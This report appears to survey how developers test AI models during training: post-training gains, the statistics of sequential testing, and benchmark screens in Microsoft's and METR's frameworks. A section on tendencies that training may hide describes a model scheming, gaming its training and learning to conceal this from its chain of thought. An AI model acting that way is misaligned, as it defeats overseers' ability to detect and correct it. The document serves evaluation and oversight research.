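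The chess experiments also suggest that letting a snapshot try each problem many times and counting any success can partly substitute for reinforcement learning, while using less compute. In the larger models, reinforcement learning raised the success rate on a single attempt but hardly changed the rate over 16 attempts, so much of the ability it brought out was already there. On hard puzzles, however, it also raised the probability of correct moves that the model had previously rated below 5 percent, and a test with a handful of attempts could easily miss those.

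### Post-training gains as equivalent compute

Points on different benchmarks are hard to compare, so Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, converted gains into training compute. When a technique helps a model reach a certain score, they estimate how many times as much training compute a model would need to reach that score without the technique. They call this multiple the compute-equivalent gain.

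"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" surveyed techniques such as fine-tuning, tool use, prompting and scaffolding. Most improved performance as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would, and some as much as a more than twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically took less than 1 percent of the compute used in the original training. A single technique that takes little compute could therefore improve a model more than the fourfold increase in compute that used to trigger Anthropic's tests. In one case, developers trained a model to judge solutions to mathematics problems, generated 100 solutions to each problem and submitted the one rated highest. A model with 6 billion parameters then outperformed one with 175 billion, which had taken about 26 times as much compute to train. Training the judge took about 0.05 percent of the original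 compute, but answering each question took 200 times as much compute as before.

The individual estimates are rough, because Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and some of the models they compared differed in more than compute. A large gain can also mean that extra training barely helps on that benchmark. The methods used to create InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, had an estimated gain of more than 3,900 at following instructions and none on many standard language tests. The gains also can't simply be multiplied together, since techniques that help with the same problem probably overlap. Today the survey is mainly useful for explaining why the gap is so wide. Step-by-step reasoning and tool use were add-ons in 2023, but developers now train models to do both, so a finished model includes gains that a pre-training snapshot lacks.

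### Ways to test a snapshot more fairly

The most direct remedy is to give every snapshot a short, standard round of post-training before testing it. Shen and colleagues did this with their mathematics model, first training each snapshot briefly at a falling learning rate, then applying the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to all of them. Using the same recipe makes the snapshots comparable, although it will still fall short of the recipe the developer eventually uses.

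*Olmo 3* gives enough detail to estimate the compute required. Its main pre-training took about 977,000 GPU-hours. One fine-tuning run used 256 GPUs for 36 hours, or about 9,200 GPU-hours, just under 1 percent of the pre-training total. A developer could reasonably do this for eight or ten snapshots. The extra 21 days of reinforcement learning on 224 GPUs took about 113,000 GPU-hours, or nearly 12 percent. Few developers would use that much compute on every snapshot, so the standard recipe will usually include only a little reinforcement learning, and the snapshot's score won't reflect most of what the full amount would add.

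A developer can also fine-tune the snapshot on the dangerous task itself. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, used this to predict abilities that a model did not yet show. On some tests, models score no better than chance until their pre-training loss falls to a certain level, after which they improve quickly. Snell and colleagues found that fine-tuning on the task makes this improvement begin in weaker models, and that more fine-tuning data makes it begin earlier still. They described performance as

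Performance = A · max(E(D) − L, 0) + B, with E(D) = k · (log D)^α + c

Here L is the model's pre-training loss, B is roughly the score from guessing, and D is the number of fine-tuning examples. E(D) is the loss at which improvement begins, and A sets how steep the improvement is. Researchers fit the curve by fine-tuning snapshots on different amounts of data. They then reduce D to the few examples in a normal prompt, which gives the loss at which a model without special fine-tuning should start to succeed.

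The team fitted this curve to snapshots of a model with 3 billion parameters and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion. It predicted the starting point to within 0.1 units of loss on all four benchmarks. The warning came about 4x ahead in compute on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but only about 2x ahead on the other two, which test common sense and grammar. A 4x warning would have covered Anthropic's whole former testing interval, while a 2x warning would have covered only the first part.

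That result is impressive, but it concerns only the point at which a model starts to beat guessing. Safety thresholds are usually much higher, and the method does not forecast how much further the model will improve. Snell and colleagues also expect it to work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills. The method also requires fine-tuning on a collection of good examples of the task, and if the capability is dangerous, this may produce a more dangerous model than the one being tested.

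Refusals also distort test scores once post-training has begun. Suppose a model's real success rate on a harmful task rises from 40 to 50 percent while it learns to refuse 30 percent of such requests. Its measured score falls from 40 to 35 percent, even though it has become more capable. Developers can avoid this error by testing a version trained to follow instructions but not to refuse. They then have to produce this extra version and guard it closely, because it would be more useful to a thief than the public one. Raw pre-training snapshots have had no refusal training, so they need this remedy less.

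### Adding a correction from earlier models

A developer that can't do much extra training can estimate the finished model's score by taking the snapshot's score and adding what its earlier models gained between the same stage of training and release. Suppose a snapshot scores 30 percent, the last two generations gained 15 and 30 points, and the threshold is 50 percent. The corrected range is 45 to 60 percent, so the finished model could end up on either side of the threshold, even though the snapshot scored well below it.

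With either gain, a snapshot scoring below 20 percent would stay under the threshold, and one scoring 35 percent or more would reach it. A score in between leaves the developer unsure which will happen, and sampling error adds to that uncertainty.

The range also understates the uncertainty. If the gain grows by another 15 points, as it did last time, it will reach 45 points and the finished model will score 75 percent. Such growth is plausible. In chess experiments, Shen and colleagues found that the best use of a larger budget was to spend a growing share of it on reinforcement learning, which would increase the gain again. A developer that has changed its post-training since the last model has even less reason to trust the old figure.

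The choice of scale can determine whether the forecast crosses the threshold. Suppose the two earlier models went from 10 to 25 percent and from 20 to 50 percent. Their gains were 15 and 30 points, as before, but their odds of success (successes divided by failures) rose by factors of three and four. Applying those factors to a snapshot at 30 percent gives a range of about 56 to 63 percent, entirely above the threshold. Two past models can't show which scale is right. In a case this close, a short round of post-training would be worth the money because it replaces part of the correction with a measurement.

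### Tendencies that later training may hide

Snapshots have so far been the weaker source of evidence, but they may be the better one for a model's tendencies, as opposed to its abilities. That possibility is the main argument for third-party assessments of training runs, in which outside evaluators would test snapshots, inspect the training data and review how the developer responded to warning signs.

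The argument concerns scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developer did not intend. A model that starts to game its training would at first have to work out how, and would probably do some of that reasoning in its written chain of thought. It would also make mistakes and get caught. Further training would penalise the misbehaviour the developer notices, which could leave a model that misbehaves only when nobody can tell. Pressure to keep reasoning short could remove signs of scheming from the chain of thought. The developer might also hide them by training the model on nicer-looking reasoning whenever it found something alarming. By release, the model could still have the tendency to scheme, with most of the evidence gone.

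For snapshot testing to work, scheming has to be visible at some point in training and then become much harder to see. Supporters of these tests think both are slightly more likely than not. Developers have reported that models reason more about how they will be graded as training goes on. This supports the first assumption but does little to support the second, since a habit that becomes more visible during training should be easy to find in the finished model. Nobody has yet shown a frontier model learning to scheme openly and then concealing it by the end of the same training run.

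A bad tendency can disappear between two snapshots because training removed it or because training taught the model to hide it, and testing the snapshots can't distinguish the two. Evaluators would need to see what the developer trained on in between, which is some of the most commercially sensitive material a company has. Falling scores on ability tests are just as ambiguous. The small OLMo 2 model's score on how-to instructions dropped from 6.39 to 5.96 during post-training, and there is no reason to suspect it of hiding anything.

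Evaluators can also miss the visible phase if they test too rarely. If it lasts three days and they test one snapshot a week, they have about a 43 percent chance of catching it. NVIDIA saved a snapshot every 25 billion tokens during pre-training, or about a thousand in total. A developer that saved post-training snapshots about as often could go back through them when something about the finished model looks wrong. Outside evaluators could do much of this testing while training continues, without delaying the release, and could start with tests that the developer runs for them on its own computers.

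## The statistics of testing the same run many times

Any test of a snapshot can be wrong by chance, and a developer that tests twenty snapshots has twenty opportunities to be wrong. Most of the remedies come from medical statisticians, who faced this problem decades ago because doctors want to check the results of a clinical trial before it ends. These remedies work well for questions about one unchanging model, but they are harder to apply to a training run because each snapshot is a new model, usually a more capable one.

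### Noise in a single test

If a model answers n independent questions and gets a share p of them right, the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in its score, is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For 100 questions and a score of 50 percent, the standard error is 5 percentage points. A 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so the model's true ability could be between about 40 and 60 percent. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions.

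The formula understates the error when questions are related. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the example of DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The simple formula gave a standard error of 0.44 points, and a version that allows for the grouping gave 1.34, three times as much. Weapons tests can have the same problem if they include several questions about one procedure. Suppose 100 questions come in 20 groups of five, with a correlation of 0.5 between answers in the same group. They carry as much information as 33 independent questions, and the standard error rises from 5 points to 8.7.

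*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates two sources of this error. Prediction noise arises because a model may answer the same question differently each time, and a developer can reduce it by asking repeatedly and averaging. Data noise comes from the choice of questions, so repeating the same ones does not reduce it. NIST, the US standards agency, similarly distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Data noise matters for a capability threshold because the threshold concerns this wider ability.

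Data noise doesn't show up in a graph of scores over a training run, because the developer normally gives every snapshot the same questions. If those questions happen to be hard enough to lower scores by 4 points, the whole curve is 4 points too low but can still look smooth. Reusing questions makes changes easier to see, since the shared error cancels out. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, Wang finds that two models' scores need to differ by about 11 points for a clear result when the analysis ignores which questions each model got right. Comparing the models question by question and averaging repeated answers reduces this to between 2 and 4 points. A developer therefore has reason to keep one fixed set of questions for measuring improvement and to draw fresh ones for judging whether the model has reached the threshold.

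Training itself adds some noise. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, found that scores on a science test varied over a range of 1.7 points across the last 30 snapshots of small models. Averaging the scores of neighbouring snapshots improved their predictions on most benchmarks. The drawback for safety is that the average lags behind the current model. If a model gains 3 points per snapshot, the average of the last five describes the model as it was two snapshots ago, when it scored 6 points lower.

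### How repeated looks multiply false alarms

If a model's true ability is exactly at a reference level, a test at the 5 percent significance level wrongly shows a difference one time in twenty. With five independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent.

The figure is lower, about 14 percent, when each look adds new data to the old, as in a clinical trial. DeMets and Lan (1994), in *Interim Analysis*, write the test statistic at look k as

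Z(k) = (Z*(1) + … + Z*(k)) / √k

where Z*(k) is the result from the kth batch alone. The fourth and fifth looks share four fifths of their data, so they tend to be wrong together. Ten looks at accumulating data still raise the false-alarm rate to 19 percent in simulations that *Sequential methods and trial protocols* describes. Ten independent tests raise it to 40 percent.

Snapshot tests are closer to the independent case, because answers from an April snapshot are evidence about the April model and a developer can't simply pool them with answers from June. But if the developer reuses the questions, the tests share part of their error, and the chance of a false alarm falls somewhat below 23 percent. A bigger problem is that developers run several tests on each snapshot. If a developer runs ten independent tests on each of five snapshots, and any one of the fifty can raise the alarm at the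 5 percent level, the chance of a false alarm is 92 percent.

### Which hypothesis bears the burden of proof

Those calculations assume that one bad result is enough to raise the alarm. If one good result is enough to clear the model, repeated testing multiplies the other error. Suppose each test wrongly flags a safe model 5 percent of the time and misses a dangerous one 10 percent of the time. For five independent tests of a model whose ability does not change, the error rates are:

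| Rule | Safe model flagged | Dangerous model missed |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm if any test crosses | 23% | 0.001% |
| Alarm if at least three cross | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| Cleared if any test passes | almost never | 41% |

The majority rule would be a poor choice during training, although it looks best here. It requires three of the five tests to flag the model, but a model that crosses the threshold just before the fifth test is unsafe at only that test. Under the first rule, the developer misses such a model 10 percent of the time.

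Few developers would openly adopt the third rule, but they can drift into it. A team gets a worrying result, suspects a fluke, tests again and accepts the second result if it is reassuring. A dangerous model is then caught only if it fails both tests, so the chance of missing it nearly doubles, from 10 percent to 19 percent. Suspecting a fluke is often reasonable, because results that set off an alarm tend to be exaggerated. In one simulation in *Sequential methods and trial protocols*, the true effect was 0.35, but the average estimate from trials that crossed the boundary was 0.53. A better response is to combine the answers from both tests, using a rule fixed in advance.

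These rules depend on whether the developer presumes that a snapshot is safe until a test shows otherwise, or dangerous until a test shows that it is below the threshold. For example, if the threshold is 50 percent on a test with 100 questions and the allowed chance of error is 5 percent, a developer that presumes safety raises the alarm only at a score of about 58 or more. One that presumes danger clears the snapshot only at about 42 or less. Scores in between are inconclusive, so the developer treats the snapshot as safe or dangerous according to its presumption.

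When each test presumes danger, the chance of ever wrongly clearing a dangerous snapshot is at most 5 percent, however many snapshots are tested. This holds if ability only rises and the developer continues training only while it can show that each snapshot is below the threshold. The developer would then have to wrongly clear the first dangerous snapshot before it could wrongly clear any later one. *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (2026) proves the general result for an unrelated problem, showing that hypotheses tested in a fixed order need no correction for repetition if testing stops at the first failure.

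This presumption causes many false alarms near the threshold. A snapshot with a true ability of 45 percent would pass this 100-question test only about a quarter of the time, a 400-question test about 64 percent of the time, and a 1,600-question test nearly always. Under this presumption, the 100-question test works like a safety buffer of 8 points, which a developer can narrow by adding questions.

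Choosing a presumption requires judging which error is worse, which statistics can't settle. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) leans towards caution, saying that models should not accidentally reach a threshold without stronger safeguards. Whichever presumption a developer chooses, proof that the score is below 50 percent applies only to the substitute tasks in the test.

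### Boundaries for a planned number of looks

Group sequential designs, the standard approach in clinical trials, set a stricter threshold at each look than a single test would, so that the overall error rate stays at the planned level. They suit a developer that tests one snapshot on batches of questions and wants to stop as soon as the result is clear.

Pocock's method uses the same boundary every time. For five looks and an overall two-sided error of 5 percent, the result has to be 2.41 standard errors from the reference level, instead of 1.96. The O'Brien-Fleming method starts with a very strict boundary and relaxes it:

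boundary at look k of 5 = 2.04 × √(5/k)

This falls from 4.56 at the first look to 2.04 at the last. With batches of 100 questions and a reference level of 50 percent, an alarm requires these scores:

| Questions so far | No correction | Pocock | O'Brien-Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 59.8 | 62.1 | 72.8 |
| 200 | 56.9 | 58.5 | 61.4 |
| 300 | 55.7 | 57.0 | 57.6 |
| 400 | 54.9 | 56.0 | 55.7 |
| 500 | 54.4 | 55.4 | 54.6 |

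Scores as far below 50 as the upper thresholds are above it would clear the snapshot, so under Pocock's method testing could stop after the first batch if the score were 37.9 or lower. Each of the two wrong conclusions then has a probability of at most about 2.5 percent.

Pocock's method stops earlier than O'Brien-Fleming when the answer is obvious but needs more questions when it isn't. *Sequential methods and trial protocols* gives an example with three looks, in which Pocock's method needs up to 15 percent more data than a single test, while O'Brien-Fleming needs under 2 percent more. When there is a real effect of the expected size, Pocock's method uses 28 percent less data than a single test on average, and O'Brien-Fleming uses 20 percent less.

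In *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026) applied Pocock's method to results from 206 models that handle both images and text. They discarded a model once it was clearly below 60 points and measured the others to within 2 points. This took 30 percent of the full set of questions, compared with 50 percent without the 60-point rule. They suggest using such rules to screen the hundreds of snapshots from a training run, though to find good and faulty models rather than dangerous ones. The savings shrink when the scores being compared are close. Comparing models less than 1.2 points apart typically took every question, and a snapshot just below a capability threshold would be a similar case.

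Both boundaries assume that the looks are planned in advance. A trial of the heart drug propranolol showed how awkward this can be. Its monitoring board stopped the trial at the sixth of seven planned looks, when the statistic reached 2.82 against a boundary of 2.23. Critics then pointed out that the board had met according to the calendar, not after equal amounts of data, and might have called extra meetings. Lan and DeMets responded with error spending, which fixes only how fast the permitted error is used up. If t is the fraction of the planned data collected so far, two common choices are

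Pocock type: α(t) = α · ln(1 + (e − 1)t)

O'Brien-Fleming type: α(t) = 2 − 2Φ(z/√t)

Here α is the total permitted error, Φ is the normal cumulative distribution and z is 1.96 when α is 5 percent. Suppose a developer plans 500 questions and looks at the results after 100 and 250. Under the Pocock type, it may use 1.5 percentage points of the permitted error at the first look and another 1.6 at the second, leaving 1.9 for later. Under the O'Brien-Fleming type, it would have used only about 0.6 points by the second look. The developer can add extra looks, because each one can use only the error that the formula has released since the last. DeMets and Lan report that someone who deliberately times the looks to get a desired result can at worst double the error rate, and that the increase is much smaller with the usual formulas.

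Developers could apply this idea to a whole training run, with t as the fraction of planned compute. The arithmetic is simpler because each snapshot gets a new test. The developer gives each test a share of the permitted false-alarm rate, and the overall rate can't exceed the sum of the shares. The developer could reserve most of the permitted rate for tests late in the run, when the model is most likely to be near the threshold, but this would make it harder to detect a model that reaches the threshold unexpectedly early.

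### Wald's sequential test

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, checks the evidence after every answer. The developer names two success rates, p₀ for a safe model and p₁ for a dangerous one, and keeps a running ratio of how likely the answers so far would be under each:

Λ = (p₁/p₀)^successes × ((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))^failures

The sequential probability ratio test raises an alarm when the likelihood ratio Λ reaches (1 − β)/α and clears the model when Λ falls to β/(1 − α), where α is the permitted rate of false alarms and β is the permitted rate of missed dangers. With α at 5 percent and β at 10 percent, these limits are 18 and about 0.105.

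If p₀ is 40 percent and p₁ is 50 percent, each success multiplies Λ by 1.25 and each failure multiplies it by 0.83, so thirteen successes in a row would raise the alarm and thirteen failures in a row would clear the model. A test with a fixed number of questions needs about 210 to achieve the same error rates. Wald's test needs about 99 on average if the true rate is 40 percent and 116 if it is 50 percent, and no other test with the same error rates has a lower average at either value. The average rises to about 160 if the true rate is 45 percent, and an unlucky test can take far longer. *AgentAssay* (2026) applies the method to checking that an AI agent still completes 90 percent of its tasks, and estimates that this takes 52 trials instead of 109 when the agent is fine.

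The two limits specify how much evidence is needed to raise an alarm or to clear the model. If the developer permits 10 percent false alarms but only 1 percent missed dangers, the alarm limit drops to 9.9 and the clearance limit to 0.011. Clearing a model with a true rate of 40 percent then takes about 190 questions on average instead of 99.

The choice of p₀ matters just as much but has less justification. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) reports that in driverless-car testing, one way of deriving the second hypothesis appears arbitrary but strongly affects how much testing is needed. In the example above, raising p₀ from 40 to 45 percent quadruples the average number of questions for a safe model, to about 400. To fully specify the test, a framework therefore has to set p₀ as well as the dangerous level.

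### Evidence that stays valid whenever testing stops

Developers rarely stick to a plan. They stop when the budget runs out, or add questions because a result looks odd. An e-value is a measure of evidence designed for this. It is a number that can't be negative and whose average is at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true. One can think of it as the money of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets against the hypothesis at fair odds. If the hypothesis is true, the gambler is unlikely to get rich. Ville's inequality makes this exact:

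P(the gambler's money ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

The method is useful because a developer that raises the alarm when the money reaches 20 has at most a 5 percent chance of ever raising a false alarm, no matter how often it checks or why it stops testing.

Suppose the hypothesis is that a model succeeds at a dangerous task at most 5 percent of the time. A suitable bet multiplies the money by 4 after each success and by about 0.84 after each failure. At a true rate of 5 percent, the average multiplier is exactly 1. Three successes in the first nine attempts bring the money to about 23, which is enough for an alarm. If the third success comes on the tenth attempt, the money is about 19, which is just too little for an alarm.

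A confidence sequence uses the same idea to produce an interval containing every success rate that the bets have not yet ruled out. With 95 percent probability, the interval contains the true rate at every moment of the test, not only at the end. This stronger guarantee makes the interval wider. After 50 successes in 100 attempts, the ordinary interval is 50 percent ± 9.8 points, while a simple confidence sequence that spreads its bets evenly over all possible success rates gives about ± 15.5 points.

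Choosing questions more carefully can recover some of that loss. *CELEUS* (2026) picks the questions where its estimates are most uncertain, estimates the rest from cheaper sources, and corrects for the resulting bias. It reached its target precision with 54 to 62 percent fewer graded answers than other methods, but the model has to stay fixed throughout.

E-values do not need that restriction if the hypothesis is that *every snapshot so far* has a success rate of at most 5 percent. Under that hypothesis, the bets remain fair or unfavourable even if the success rate changes between snapshots, so the developer can carry the money from one snapshot to the next. None of the earlier methods allows this as easily.

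Carrying the money over from one snapshot to the next also carries over the losses. If an early snapshot fails 100 attempts in a row, the gambler is left with about 0.00000003. If a later snapshot succeeds 20 percent of the time, the gambler then needs about 144 attempts to reach 20, compared with about 21 from a fresh start. To avoid this, the gambler can hold some money back for later snapshots. With five planned snapshots, the gambler can stake 0.2 on each, and the false-alarm guarantee still holds. Even if all the earlier stakes are lost, a fifth snapshot that succeeds 20 percent of the time triggers an alarm after about 33 attempts.

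### Testing a model that keeps improving

The loss of early stakes is a sign of a deeper mismatch. Most of these methods ask whether a fixed quantity is above some level, while a developer wants to know when a rising quantity passes it. Change detection is closer to that question. The best-known method is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) defines as

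S₀ = 0, Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + Zᵢ)

where Zᵢ is the evidence from observation i that a change has happened. The alarm goes off when S reaches a chosen limit h. Because S never falls below zero, a long quiet period builds up no debt. A higher limit gives fewer false alarms and later detection.

Suppose snapshots normally score 30 on a 100-question test, and a rise to 40 would be worrying. The developer subtracts the midpoint, 35, from each score and sets the alarm threshold h at 10. Scores of 29, 32, 30, 37, 39 and 40 give running sums of 0, 0, 0, 2, 6 and 11, so the alarm goes off at the sixth snapshot. A single test at the 1 percent level would raise an alarm only at a score of about 41 or higher, which none of the six reaches. By a standard approximation, this rule gives a false alarm about once in 600 snapshots while ability stays at 30.

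*Sequential Change Point Detection for PSK Modulation Switching* (2026), a paper on radio signals, explains that the evidence has to drift downward before the change, or the sum will eventually cross the limit without any change. In a training run, the scores drift upward from the start, so CUSUM would raise the alarm about ordinary progress unless the developer subtracts the expected improvement and watches for anything faster.

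A detector can miss most changes when it has no stable baseline. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) studied a different problem, detecting when a chatbot's performance begins to deteriorate during long conversations. In one replay, the best version caught only 6.7 percent of the changes because the decline started at the first turn, leaving no stable period for comparison. Rules tuned on one model also failed on two others. CUSUM caught 6 of 18 declines in one and 1 of 18 in the other. A simpler threshold rule caught 11 and 16 but gave false alarms in 6 and 3 of the 12 stable conversations. A developer that tunes a detector on its last training run should expect similar trouble with the next.

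Fitting a curve to all the snapshots avoids the need for a stable baseline. Suppose five snapshots, each with twice the compute of the one before, score 20, 25, 30, 35 and 40 on separate sets of 100 questions, and the threshold is 50. The last score alone has a standard error of 4.9 points and a one-sided 95 percent upper limit of about 48. Fitting a straight line to all five scores reduces the standard error at the last snapshot to about 3.5 points and the upper limit to about 46. The developer can be fairly confident that the current snapshot is below the threshold.

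The same line predicts 45 at the next doubling, with an upper limit of about 53. The evidence is therefore enough to clear the current snapshot, but not to justify waiting for another doubling before the next test. None of the tests of a fixed quantity provides this forecast, which a developer needs to set the testing interval. The forecast assumes that the line continues, so a sudden jump in ability would make it wrong. The gain in precision also depends on using separate questions for each snapshot. If every test used the same 100 questions, the data noise would shift the whole line, and fitting more snapshots would not reduce that error.

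### Sequential methods in AI evaluation so far

Researchers have recently published a lot on stopping AI tests early, mostly to save money. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 119 papers on making evaluation cheaper. The stopping rules it describes are mainly meant to produce a precise score, compare models reliably or find the best model within a fixed budget, although some are used to accept or reject a model.

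*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a tool that the UK AI Security Institute designed with safety testing in mind. The tool stops testing once its estimate of a model's score is precise enough, which saved between 57 and 97 percent of the planned trials in nine experiments. Any such rule risks stopping before it sees a rare success, since a model that succeeds 1 percent of the time has a 37 percent chance of failing 100 attempts in a row. When the estimated success rate is below 1 percent, the tool therefore treats its uncertainty as five times larger and keeps testing for longer. The nine main experiments never activated this safeguard because even the weakest model scored about 5 percent, but Pilditch tested it separately.

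Two other papers come closer to monitoring a training run. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) applies change detection across training snapshots to find when a model begins to prefer grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones. It analyzes a completed series of snapshots, so no decisions had to be made during training. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, use e-values to check whether a new version of a model behaves differently from an old one. They removed the safety training from three open models and tested for a rise in toxic language. The test detected even the least altered versions of one model, Llama 3, almost 80 percent of the time, and its false alarm rate stayed below 5 percent for all three models.

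Richter and colleagues mention detecting dangerous capabilities as a possible use of their test, which can ignore changes smaller than a chosen tolerance. A training run would need a large tolerance, since every snapshot differs from the last. The test also assumes that nothing important has changed, and raises an alarm only if the evidence shows otherwise.

None of these papers applies a sequential method to dangerous-capability tests on successive snapshots of a training run, and no other published study seems to have done so by early December 2026. The error rates in the examples above therefore come from mathematics and from other fields. Developers that keep snapshots from past runs could measure the real rates. They would apply a rule to a run's snapshots in order, test each snapshot thoroughly, and use those results to see how early or late the rule would have triggered.

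## General benchmarks as a screen for dangerous capabilities

Direct tests of dangerous capabilities take too much work to run on every model that a large company trains. Some developers therefore first run general benchmarks, such as tests of mathematics, reasoning and programming, which can be scored automatically and repeated often. Specialists then test only the high-scoring models directly, to see whether they could help someone make a weapon or carry out a cyberattack.

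General benchmarks can screen for dangerous capabilities if those capabilities rise with general ability. On the whole they do, but the correlation is loose enough that a screen can miss some dangerous models, especially specialised ones.

### How much work a screen saves

Suppose a company has 20 models, 2 of which are dangerous. Its screen catches 90 percent of dangerous models and clears 80 percent of safe ones. On average it flags 1.8 dangerous models and 3.6 safe ones, or 5.4 in total, so only one flag in three is correct.

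A false alarm is acceptable at this stage because it leads only to a direct test. If screening takes two working days per model and a direct test takes ten, directly testing all 20 models would take 200 working days, while screening them all and directly testing 5.4 would take 94.

The misses are more worrying. The screen has a 19 percent chance of clearing at least one of the two dangerous models. The company can reduce that chance by flagging models at a lower score, but it would then have to run more of the direct tests.

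| Screen | Dangerous models out of 20 | Average number flagged | Working days | Chance of missing at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, clears 80% | 2 | 5.4 | 94 | 19% |
| Catches 98%, clears 60% | 2 | 9.2 | 132 | 4% |
| Catches 90%, clears 80% | 10 | 11 | 150 | 65% |

In the last row, half of the models are dangerous, so the screen saves less work and will probably miss at least one dangerous model. Screening therefore suits a company with many weak models and a few strong ones, and becomes less useful as more of its models approach a threshold.

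Direct tests miss some dangerous models too. If the benchmark screen flags 90 percent of dangerous models and direct tests catch 90 percent of those, the two stages together catch 81 percent.

Running the same screen several times does little to reduce misses, because a general benchmark misses dangerous models mostly by measuring the wrong thing, and repeating it doesn't change what it measures.

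### Microsoft's framework

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, revised in February 2026, has the most detailed published version of this approach. The company screens its most advanced models on six general abilities:

- general reasoning
- scientific and mathematical reasoning
- reasoning over long texts
- spatial understanding
- autonomy, planning and tool use
- advanced software engineering

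The company runs the screen during pre-training, after pre-training, after post-training and before deployment, then at least every six months to catch gains from fine-tuning and new tools. The 2025 version of its safety policy, which METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes, did not include the test after post-training. With this test, the company can learn earlier about gains that previously might have appeared only in the test before deployment.

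The screen covers any model that counts as a frontier model under laws such as the EU's AI Act, California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act. It also covers existing models that Microsoft fine-tunes with more than a third of the compute used to train the base model. If another company made the base model and its training compute is unknown, Microsoft uses a third of 10²⁵ operations as the threshold.

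A model that demonstrates "frontier capabilities" goes on to a deeper assessment. Testers try to draw out its full ability in areas such as weapons and cyberattacks, using fine-tuning, tools and teams of agents where these help. They also consider how much the model adds to what people can do with existing tools, including open models. Microsoft then rates the model's risk in each area as low, medium, high or critical. A high or critical rating requires further review and stronger safeguards before deployment. Every model due for screening gets basic security, whatever the result.

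The framework doesn't specify what score counts as a frontier capability or how Microsoft combines the six abilities. This gives the company room to respond to surprises, but an outsider who knew all the scores still couldn't tell whether a model should have gone on to the deeper assessment.

Microsoft is more specific about which benchmarks it will use. A benchmark must be one on which the best models typically score below 70 percent, measure an advanced general ability rather than a narrow application, and have enough questions to average out random variation in the answers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the 70 percent rule and the six abilities from the earlier version, so neither is new in 2026.

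Microsoft has the 70 percent rule because a benchmark can't distinguish between strong models once they all score near the maximum. The drawback is that Microsoft will have to keep replacing its benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that models tend to score near the maximum on a benchmark within one to three years. After each replacement, Microsoft can't compare new models' scores with earlier ones unless it also runs the new benchmark on its old models.

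A fixed limit of 70 percent also assumes that a perfect model would score 100. ExploitGym, a test of exploiting real software flaws, is a counterexample. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports its creators' estimate that only 60 to 70 percent of the problems have a solution of the required kind. A model that solved every solvable problem could score 65 percent, and the benchmark would still pass Microsoft's rule. Measuring saturation against the highest achievable score would be better, but developers often don't know that score.

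### Choosing the score that triggers direct tests

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template for developers whose models are still well behind the best. Unlike Microsoft, a developer that adopts it has to write down the scores that act as triggers. The template leaves the trigger scores blank and lists the scores of known models and human experts for reference.

To avoid the full tests, a model must stay below every trigger score on two lists. One list covers general benchmarks, such as academic questions, mathematics and programming, and the other covers easy-to-run tests more closely related to the dangerous capabilities. One of these tests is ProtocolQA, a set of questions about laboratory procedures. METR gives reference scores of 79 percent for human experts, 73.1 percent for OpenAI's o1-preview and 57.4 percent for GPT-4o, and advises setting the trigger well below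 all three. If a model reaches any trigger score on either list, the stricter rules apply immediately, including full tests and possibly a halt to development.

The requirement to stay below every score matters because an average can hide a dangerous strength. A model that is excellent at using tools but poor at spatial reasoning may have an ordinary average, even though tool use is the skill that matters for a cyberattack.

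METR quotes the single trigger chosen by Magic, a start-up that builds coding models. If a model scores above 50 percent on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench at the end of a training run, the company must add a full set of dangerous-capability tests and planned safeguards to its policy before substantial further development or public release. It must halt development if the tests aren't ready. The trigger was realistic, since METR's template lists a score of 48.8 percent for the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet on problems from spring 2024.

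Magic's rule lets a small company put off designing expensive tests until it needs them, and the threat of a halt gives it a reason to start early. But the company checks the score only at the end of a run, when the model may already be far past 50 percent. The score also measures programming, which is a reasonable guide to cyber ability but a much weaker guide to ability in biology.

Fixed scores go out of date. METR's example uses the frontier of early 2024, so almost any ambitious new model would now trigger the full tests, which is wasteful if later models have passed thorough tests. G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, has a rule that can be updated with new evidence. If its model scores lower on relevant benchmarks than an outside model that evaluators have found definitely below a threshold, G42 presumes that its own model is too.

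Comparing a model with the frontier instead is riskier, because the frontier advances while the level at which a model becomes dangerous stays fixed. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds that the best openly downloadable model, GLM-5.3, matches the best closed models of six or seven months earlier. If the frontier crossed a threshold a year ago, a model half a year behind it has also crossed that threshold. The Frontier Model Forum accepts skipping the full tests for models well below the frontier, which was sensible while the frontier itself was safe. A developer should now check what frontier models could do when they were at the level its own model has reached.

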